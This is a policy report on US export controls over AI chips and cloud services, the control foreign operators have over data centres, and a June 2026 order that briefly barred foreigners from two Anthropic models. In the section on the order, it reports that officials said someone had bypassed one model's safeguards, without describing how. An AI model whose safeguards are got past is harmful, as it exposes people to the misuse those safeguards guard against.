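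CIMB, a Malaysian bank, expected Malaysia to lose more than any other country in South-east Asia. In its worst case, a six-month disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction would together lower growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. This is a small loss for an economy growing at about 5 per cent a year, and it does not obviously explain why Malaysia agreed so readily. But Malaysia had little to gain from refusing. American suppliers have to obey American law whatever Malaysia decides, so a refusal would not have brought in more chips and might have led to penalties on other trade.

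An individual operator has more room to refuse. A Malaysian data centre that ignored the February deadline could keep running the chips it had, but it would risk legal penalties and the loss of future supply. An operator that plans to expand or replace its hardware soon therefore has good reason to comply, while one that has just filled its data centre with new chips could hold out for several years.

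### Diversion and substitutes

The controls weaken if forbidden chips reach China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips were found in a data centre used by the state-owned China Telecom. Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* says new research has also raised the question of whether the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gained access to chips from Nvidia's restricted Blackwell generation.

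The largest case under investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore with a Malaysian subsidiary. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and suspicions that some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies evading the controls.

None of this shows how many chips China has obtained illegally. Renting chips was also easier than smuggling them to hide behind a lawful contract, so the cases investigators found may not be representative of either. Diversion clearly reduces American leverage over China, but it has increased American leverage over the countries the chips pass through, because it gave Washington a reason to require licences for exports to them.

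Chinese buyers' main alternative to American chips is a domestic processor such as Huawei's Ascend. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that many Chinese operators still prefer Nvidia for performance and reliability, and that Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly trained models in South-east Asia to get round the restrictions. Training abroad suggests that domestic chips were not yet an adequate replacement, at least for training large models. The new rule gives Chinese buyers a stronger reason to work on a replacement.

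Huawei could also sell to the five countries. Malaysia's planned disclosure law would exempt processors that American controls don't cover, which might include Chinese ones. But the Bureau warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. A Malaysian data centre that switched to Huawei to avoid needing an American licence might therefore still need one.

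### What the sellers give up

The earlier controls cost American chip companies less than the fall in Chinese sales suggests, because some of the demand moved to data centres in neighbouring countries. The new rule threatens that business too. The reported Megaspeed deals suggest that a single customer can be worth billions of dollars. Washington has limited the damage by exempting American-owned data centres in the five countries and allowing some sales to China. Amir said that Western companies run most of Malaysia's largest cloud data centres, and much of the market there may therefore be unaffected.

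Before the rule appeared, Nvidia began requiring its data-centre partners to do 51 per cent of their business with non-Chinese customers and to join its tracking system, Fleet Intelligence. The 51 per cent condition resembles the Bureau's older test of whether a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre, but it is much looser than the new threshold. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's 51 per cent condition. If a single Chinese customer rented all 4,900, the data centre would be more than six times over the Bureau's limit.

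Frieden's point about domestic pressure fits the history of these rules. The Diffusion Rule set limits on American companies' sales to most of the world, and the government dropped it after the companies and foreign governments protested. The November rule mainly affects sales that benefit China, which few politicians in Washington want to defend. It is therefore probably the more credible threat, though it is less ambitious.

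### The arguments over the rule

The government argues that renting a chip gives a company the same ability to train a dangerous model as owning one. The dangers listed in the rule's text are weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. The aim is to keep companies from circumventing existing limits while American technology spreads for legitimate uses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, welcomes the restrictions as overdue but says Beijing might retaliate. China could do so through its hold on rare earths.

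Critics have focused on legal questions about the rule. The Bureau issued it without first asking for public comment, and its announcement describes the text as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The firm also doubts whether the Bureau has the authority for everything in the rule. Under earlier official guidance, selling computing power was a service outside export controls, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to such services. The House of Representatives had passed the bill, but the Senate had not.

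The rule also affects companies from friendly countries. Another provision requires chip factories to have a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless the Bureau has approved the designer or the designer qualifies for authorised status. Holland & Knight note that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify for that status, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

If a court agreed with WilmerHale's doubts, the Bureau might lose its power over chips that data centres already have. It would probably keep its power to refuse new shipments, which is based on a much older reading of export law. Operators would then be freer to serve Chinese customers with the chips they own, but they would still have to consider whether the Bureau might respond by refusing their next shipment.

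## Foreign-run data centres and cloud services

An American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia is subject to two governments. Malaysia controls the land, the power supply and the planning permission, and its police can enter the building. The United States can give orders to the company that runs the machines. Many governments want data centres at home so that they can control them, but they have only partial control when a foreign company operates the site.

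### Jurisdiction by territory and by nationality

A state can claim legal authority, or jurisdiction, on several grounds. The territorial principle covers conduct in its territory or with substantial effects there. The nationality principle covers its own citizens and companies wherever they act. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) calls the operator of a data centre a "jurisdictional hook", because the operator's home government can use the nationality principle to reach machines in another country.

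The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them, as Chavez (2026) explains in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*. American intelligence agencies have a similar power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, cite research suggesting that China's National Intelligence Law has comparable effects.

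The CLOUD Act is harder to escape than the authority Washington used on SWIFT after 2001. SWIFT could shield messages sent within Europe by keeping them out of its American centre, but the CLOUD Act still applies to data moved out of the United States if the same American company holds it.

The CLOUD Act only covers the disclosure of data, so the US government needs another power, such as sanctions, to stop a company from serving a customer. A legal claim is also not the same as actual control, which Richardson and colleagues note depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. A host state can fine the local subsidiary or seize the machines, but the machines are probably of little use without the operator's software and passwords.

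Lehdonvirta and colleagues draw on research by Gjesvik to show that undersea cables have changed in a similar way. Groups of national telephone companies used to own the cables jointly, and most cables came ashore at a few places in the United States and Britain. Since about 2010, the big cloud companies have laid their own cables between data centres around the world. The network has spread geographically while its ownership has become more concentrated, so a company's home state matters more than where its cables land.

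### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far nationality jurisdiction could reach. They asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where it found nothing clear, they searched by hand. They reviewed every entry themselves and found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

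| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for nearly half of the investment because they include many of the most expensive sites. Chinese companies' sites outside China make up 6 per cent of projects and 1 per cent of investment. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share of investment at about 53 per cent, but they count Chinese companies' sites inside China as foreign-operated. Without those sites, the share is about 49 per cent.

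The American share of investment is between 48 per cent, if none of the unidentified operators is American, and 84 per cent, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for about 75 per cent.

To estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could reach, Richardson and colleagues added an outside estimate that 54 per cent of it is on American soil. The remaining 46 per cent, multiplied by the American operators' 48 per cent, adds 22 points:

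0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The 76 per cent figure is rough. It uses money as a measure of compute, although land, labour and imported equipment cost more in some countries than in others. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building boom, and include planned sites that may never open. China publishes little about its data centres, which probably inflates the American share. Asking about "sovereign" projects may also have turned up more government-backed schemes than ordinary commercial ones.

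The geographical pattern is probably more reliable than the totals. Richardson and colleagues could link investment to American but not Chinese operators in 26 countries, and to Chinese but not American operators in eight, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. They could link investment to both in only five. A government that fell out with its main cloud supplier would therefore often have no operator from the rival power already working in the country.

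### Location, provider and chips

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide the question of who controls a country's compute into three levels: how much AI compute is on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They examined three American, three Chinese and three European cloud providers, which together have about 70 per cent of the world market.

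ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these providers had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres, and that 132 of them offered AI chips. Of those 132, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. But American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. At least 61 of the American-run regions were therefore outside the United States, and non-European companies ran at least 21 of the 27 in the EU.

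| Place | AI compute on its territory? | Home-owned provider? | Home-designed chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes, though mostly made in Taiwan |
| China | Yes | Yes | Partly: older Nvidia chips were the most common in 2023 |
| European Union | Yes | For six regions at most | Mostly not |
| Brazil | Yes, the only such country in South America | None among the nine | Mostly not |
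| Kenya | None from the nine | None among the nine | Does not arise |

The EU has slightly more AI regions on its territory than the United States, but far fewer of its own providers. Brazil is far ahead of Kenya when regions are counted by location, but level with it when they are counted by the provider's home country. Kenyan start-ups rent capacity overseas, and some work at night because it is cheaper then. But Brazilians who use an American company's data centres in Brazil and Kenyans who use the same company's data centres abroad both depend on that company to keep their accounts open.

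The level that matters most depends on what a government is worried about. Compute located in its own territory is subject to its courts and can make supply more secure, but uses local electricity, water and land. The provider's nationality determines which foreign government can demand data or order the service cut off. The chip supplier's nationality matters when a data centre expands or replaces its hardware, because the buyer may then need an American export licence even if it owns everything else.

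The census counts regions rather than chips. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who used the same method in the earlier *Compute North vs. Compute South*, warn that the number of chips varies greatly between regions and that providers keep it secret. This helps explain why Chinese companies appear much larger by number of sites than by investment. In October 2023 they ran 97 of the 316 "availability zones" (groups of one to three large data centres) that the leading American and Chinese providers had in 37 other countries and territories. That is 31 per cent of the zones, whereas Richardson and colleagues put the Chinese share of investment at 1 per cent. Chinese sites may be smaller or cheaper, and Richardson and colleagues may have missed many of them. The 316 also include zones in Hong Kong, which the study counts separately from mainland China.

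Lehdonvirta and colleagues used the same 316 zones to test why some countries host more American clouds and others more Chinese ones. Countries that imported relatively more from one of the two powers hosted more of its zones, while countries with a history of military disputes with one hosted fewer. They conclude that host governments have a real choice when two powers compete, and that this choice shapes the network more than great-power pressure does. But the data cover only one point in time, and the associations are no longer statistically significant once the model accounts for differences specific to each country.

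### Three cut-offs by Microsoft

Three disputes in 2025 involved Microsoft, but the decision to cut off service had a different origin in each.

On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. On 15 May, Quell (2025) reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

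Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His statement does not establish who disconnected Khan. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft was in contact with the court during the disconnection. Another Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, told a British parliamentary committee that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off the email. The company later asked Parliament to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

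Milward also described discussions about Khan between Microsoft, the court and the American government. If the court closed the account itself, it may have done so to protect its remaining services, and American sanctions would still have been the reason. JusticeInfo reports that the United States later sanctioned four of the court's judges as well.

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner with about 8 per cent of the country's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The Russian company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of Nayara, which the EU put under sanctions on 18 July 2025. Ten days later, on Monday 28 July, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams and other services, according to Rediff (2025). The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports that Nayara complained it had lost access to its own data and to products it had fully paid for.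 Nayara went to court the same day, and Microsoft restored full service at 10 a.m. that Wednesday, before the hearing.

The sanctions that led to the suspension came from the EU, not the United States or India. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) quotes Nayara as blaming Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of European law. Microsoft said it was committed to its customers in India and was still in talks with European authorities, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

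The court never decided whether Microsoft had broken the contract. It recorded only that the immediate grievance was over and that Nayara could return if the problem recurred, although Nayara said the case had been closed in its favour. The lawsuit probably led Microsoft to restore services sooner, though Microsoft may also have changed its mind about what EU law required. Nayara cut production at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, not to the loss of software.

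In the Israeli case, Microsoft cut off services without a government order. On 6 August, *The Guardian* published allegations that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. In late September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, based on its own rule against helping with mass surveillance of civilians. He wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and decides, like any company, what to offer its customers.

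Only the Khan case involved the law of Microsoft's home country, the United States. In the Nayara case, Microsoft applied European sanctions to an Indian customer, so a state may gain leverage over a cloud company because the company does a lot of business in its market. India used the same kind of leverage through its own courts. Such leverage is one of the few counterweights available to a country without large domestic cloud companies.

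All three cut-offs affected a single person, company or military unit. They show that a supplier can single out one customer and cut it off within days. They are poor evidence of what would happen if a government ordered a supplier to stop serving a whole country, because the lost revenue and diplomatic damage would be far greater.

### What sovereign cloud and AI packages hand over

Cloud companies have responded to these worries by selling "sovereign" versions of their services. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) compares what Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI sell under that name.

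| Offer | What passes to the buyer | What stays with the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-run cloud with added controls, such as Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | Choice of where the data stays; encryption keys | Ownership, daily operation and the ability to suspend service |
| Partner-run cloud, such as S3NS and Bleu in France | Daily operation and administrative access, through a local company | The underlying technology |
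| Disconnected cloud, such as Google Distributed Cloud | Operation by approved local staff, without a link to the supplier's network | The technology and new versions of it |
| Nvidia's "AI factories" | Machines in the country, usually run by a national telephone company | Chip design, future chips and much of the software |
| OpenAI for Countries | Local hosting in some cases; adaptation to local languages and needs | The model itself, which buyers cannot inspect or retrain |

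Customer-held encryption keys protect against disclosure because an order under the CLOUD Act produces only scrambled text if Microsoft cannot read the data. Ordinarily encrypted data has to be decrypted while a computer processes it, but a technique called confidential computing hides the data from the cloud provider even then. At least two American companies offered it in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa by April 2026, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Confidential computing costs more than ordinary cloud computing.

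Neither technique prevents a cut-off, because a supplier that cannot read a customer's data can still close the account. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that the added controls leave customers exposed to American law.

A cloud run by a local partner removes more of that exposure. The French defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs Google's technology, while Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. Only the French operator could carry out an American order to close a customer's account, and it has no duty to obey. The American government could still forbid Google or Microsoft to support the service, and the operator's software would then slowly go out of date.

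Amazon owns its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries, keeps it separate from its global network, and staffs it with EU residents. Older sovereign clouds also promised staff "based" in a region, but Lawfare calls the difference between residents and citizens crucial. Under the nationality principle, an American engineer in Frankfurt is still subject to American law. Amazon plans to move to staff who are EU citizens, but the service will still belong to an American company.

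Some governments want more control than these companies usually offer. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes governments demanding that only their own citizens run the service, that copies of the source code be kept in the country and, in some cases, that local owners hold a majority stake. A country with the code and people who understand it could keep the service running after a cut-off and perhaps repair it.

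Nvidia and OpenAI sell different things under the same label. Nvidia had led or supported AI factories in 25 countries by June 2026. Its buyers own their machines, which would keep running through an ordinary commercial dispute. But switching to chips from AMD or Intel would mean rewriting a lot of code, and both companies are also American. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships, which mostly offer adapted access to models it still owns. It can also withdraw for commercial reasons, as it did when it shelved its Stargate data-centre project in Britain.

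Keeping all data at home also carries risks. In March 2021 a fire at the French company OVH's data centre in Strasbourg destroyed the data of thousands of customers who had no copy elsewhere. Iranian strikes this year knocked out two of Amazon's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates, where Emirati rules on keeping data in the country had limited the use of backups abroad. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine moved its critical government registers to American clouds. A foreign operator was safer for Ukraine because the most likely threat came from Russia, not from the American government.

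These costs are a reason to reserve the strictest arrangements for a few systems. ITIF's *From Sovereignty to Control*, a paper on Canadian policy from a Washington think tank, supports them only for defence, intelligence and a small set of highly sensitive government systems. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* judges that it would be inefficient and probably infeasible for Australia to run all the AI it needs on domestically owned compute.

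### The American AI Exports Program

The US government has begun to promote such packages itself. Under the American AI Exports Program, which opened for applications in April 2026, companies form groups that offer chips, cloud services, models and applications together. The Department of Commerce chooses which groups to support. Selected groups can get diplomatic help and possibly priority for export credit, loan guarantees and development finance. Most American AI exports will still go through ordinary commercial channels.

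The White House says it aims to help countries build "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology". Chavez finds that this gives the buyer control at the point of use, over how a system is configured and what rules govern it. But the advanced chips, the leading models and the underlying cloud technology remain American or under American control.

Chavez notes that by February 2026, officials had not promised that access would continue if export policy changed, or that buyers could keep running a system after a break with the supplier. They also had not said whether buyers could add Chinese models to an American package. Companies that commented on the plans told the Commerce Department it should address customers' fear of being cut off.

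CNAS suggests making the packages more acceptable by including American open-weight models and favouring bids with local partners. In Honduras, the California company MeetKai worked through the state telephone company, Hondutel. Local partners give the host country a share of the work and perhaps some operating skill, but the US government could still refuse an export licence for the next chips.

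Chavez proposes clear rules on when Washington may suspend a service, and a right for buyers to move their systems elsewhere. These terms would give up some American leverage over existing buyers, but without them more countries may decline to buy or look for alternatives. Chavez counted about 40 government-backed sovereign AI projects in roughly 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 by January 2026. Many of them, including India's, still run on American chips.

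## The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two AI models

In June 2026, two months after opening its AI export programme, the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from two of the most capable American AI models. American chip rules rank countries, but this order treated all foreigners alike, whether British or Chinese. The ban lasted less than three weeks.

### From launch to shutdown

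Anthropic released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners, who use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* puts their number at around 50.

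On Friday 12 June at 5.21 pm, Anthropic received an order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

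On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reddie (2026) describes the recipients as major American companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

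| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Customers worldwide | About 50 trusted partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Listed US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | Customers worldwide | The listed organisations, while Anthropic discussed adding others with the government |

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, became available again first, probably because officials can vet a list of named organisations but not the general public. Nationality no longer mattered for people at approved organisations. An Indian engineer at an approved American company could use the model again, but an unlisted organisation in Delhi could not.

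The shutdown went further than the order because Anthropic did not know which of its users were foreign. A supplier can exclude some users only if it can tell them apart. SWIFT, for example, can disconnect one bank and leave the rest connected because it can identify each one. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. If it does collect this data, a second order could cut off foreigners alone. That would harm the United States less, so a threat to do it would be more believable.

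### A private letter and a disputed export

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can use to privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Bureau had sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of these letters for AI models unprecedented. The letter threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

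The government gave two reasons. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials also told Anthropic that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that the same standard would block nearly all new model releases. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global. Outsiders can do little to check either account because the letter gave no details of the concern.

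Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet it applied to foreigners from every country. The government could answer that a user in a friendly country might pass access on to an unfriendly country, the same worry that led it to require licences for chips going to Malaysia.

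It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which is how the order could cover Anthropic's foreign staff. But a customer who queries a model sees only its answers, not its weights or code. In 2016 the Bureau said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside export controls.

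The government might reply that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but under export law, showing that version to a foreigner in the United States is not an export.

The November rule on renting chips raises a similar doubt about services, but it applies to suppliers who ship chips, and Anthropic was not shipping anything in June.

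A court may never settle the matter. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the law requires for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler later said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not have to.

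### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an order that seemed to promise a gentler approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told officials to design a framework that developers could choose to join. It has three steps:

1. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model".
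2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to anyone else.
3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order says that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models, and the administration relies on that clause when it calls the framework voluntary. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a White House official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI ...". Just Security says the order could not lawfully have created a licensing system, because it invoked no statute that allows one.

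Critics point to what companies did next. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Early in July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also called the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime. CNBC's sources said the government would now have to approve Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of early users.

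Kessler partly conceded the point when he told the committee that developers who ignore the order's process now know the Bureau has other "tools at our disposal" for restricting their models. No law requires developers to submit their models, but those that decline risk receiving a letter like Anthropic's. A formal licensing law might suit foreign customers better, since it would probably include published criteria and a right of appeal. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a statute with a transparent process.

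The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it private. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models and does not restrict open-weight models after their release. They could not say whether foreign governments might qualify as trusted partners.

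American companies were meanwhile eager to join. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed sharing with foreign governments among the matters it left unclear. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis.)

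On 3 December, US officials met six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to set dates for a separate September accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. None of the dates concerns access for foreign governments.

### What allied governments asked for

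The leaders of the G7 group of large industrial democracies met at Evian in France three days after the letter. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, delegates asked Lutnick about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, diplomats told Reuters (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). French President Macron said he expected progress on broadening access within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026). He called the American order a "strictly nationalist" reaction but welcomed Washington's recognition that such models could be dangerous, Newsday (2026) reports.

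*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the leaders did not discuss the order when they met Trump and the AI companies. This does not necessarily contradict Reuters, whose sources described private conversations. The summit produced no exemption, and the relief that came two weeks later applied to everyone.

Britain had as good a claim to an exemption as any country, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Downing Street lobbied for one, but a source quoted in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* gave it "zero chance". Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the country needed more "sovereign AI capability".

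The day before the ban, a group of forecasters published a scenario in which the United States ranks countries' access to AI by alliance. They put Britain in the top group because it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (New Statesman, 2026). The actual order gave no ally preferential access.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He thought it would be a mistake to accept the dependence and fail to diversify.

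The Wire reported that India had gained access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, at the start of June. After the ban, the government asked its policy think tank, Niti Aayog, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy, according to The Free Press Journal's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Others proposed a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, or greater use of open-source and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

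All three governments reacted as Clayton and colleagues would predict, by looking for a better outside option. Building one takes years, and the ban ended before any of them could have made much progress. University of Surrey researchers suggest that Britain take the quicker route of negotiating guarantees of access with the American government instead of relying on commercial contracts.

### A show of power or an improvised safety measure

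Some observers took the order as a demonstration of power over allies, and the administration's wider conduct gives that reading some support. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the restrictions as part of a transactional approach to alliances, in which partners have to help the United States win the AI race. Fortune (2026) reports that when the department lifted the controls, Lutnick said it had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. In late June, while the ban was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains.

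But coercion normally involves a demand, and accounts of the episode don't mention Washington demanding anything of an allied government. The talks that ended the ban were with Anthropic, which promised the US government earlier access to new models, staff to work beside its testers and computing power for its research. Washington refused to exempt Britain, though an exemption would have been an obvious way to show allies the benefits of cooperating. City AM reports that officials had wanted to make Anthropic withdraw the models altogether and had not set out to target Britain or Europe.

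The evidence fits a hurried safety measure better. No statute clearly empowered the government to stop a company from releasing a model at home, but export law let it act within hours. The ban on foreigners also cut off everyone else, because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The cited regulation was a poor match for the people it affected, which also seems to reflect haste. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. In remarks reported by PYMNTS, he said officials had dismissed the risks and hired too few experts, and were left with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

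Export control was not quite the only option, though. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and the administration says Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the original concern. If officials had already decided to compel the company, they had few alternatives to export control. According to Harvard Law Review, the president's sanctions powers would have been an even shakier basis, partly because sanctions law protects the free flow of information.

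Neither reading gives much weight to the government's quarrel with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk only months before. The Center for American Progress cites that dispute as a reason to distrust the order, though it accepts that another administration might legitimately have done something similar. Kessler's remark about "tools at our disposal" was a warning to developers, which suggests the Bureau saw them as the main audience.

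Leverage does not depend on why the government acted. Allies now know that Washington can withdraw a model they use, and that a close alliance may not protect them. A trusted-partner list that included foreign governments would also let officials favour one ally over another, which the blanket ban did not do. In Nexon and Wright's terms, it would allow a separate bargain with each country. So although the United States made no demand in June, that is weak evidence about how it would use the same power in a dispute over trade or regulation.

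### Costs to the United States

After the order, American companies lost access to both models along with everyone else. Dozens of security specialists, including staff at Nvidia and Zoom, warned in an open letter that the ban could leave Western networks less secure. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use their own company's newest models. HSF Kramer notes that other multinational companies faced a similar problem, because a team in the United States might not be allowed to share a tool with foreign colleagues.

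Anthropic probably lost little foreign revenue directly, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could fall back on the company's other models. Lost trust could cost it more. Buyers in India, its second-largest market, now have to allow for the chance of another shutdown. Macron said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could switch it off at any moment. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner, which said this was the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using and expected it to happen again. The ban also undercut the Commerce Department's own export programme.

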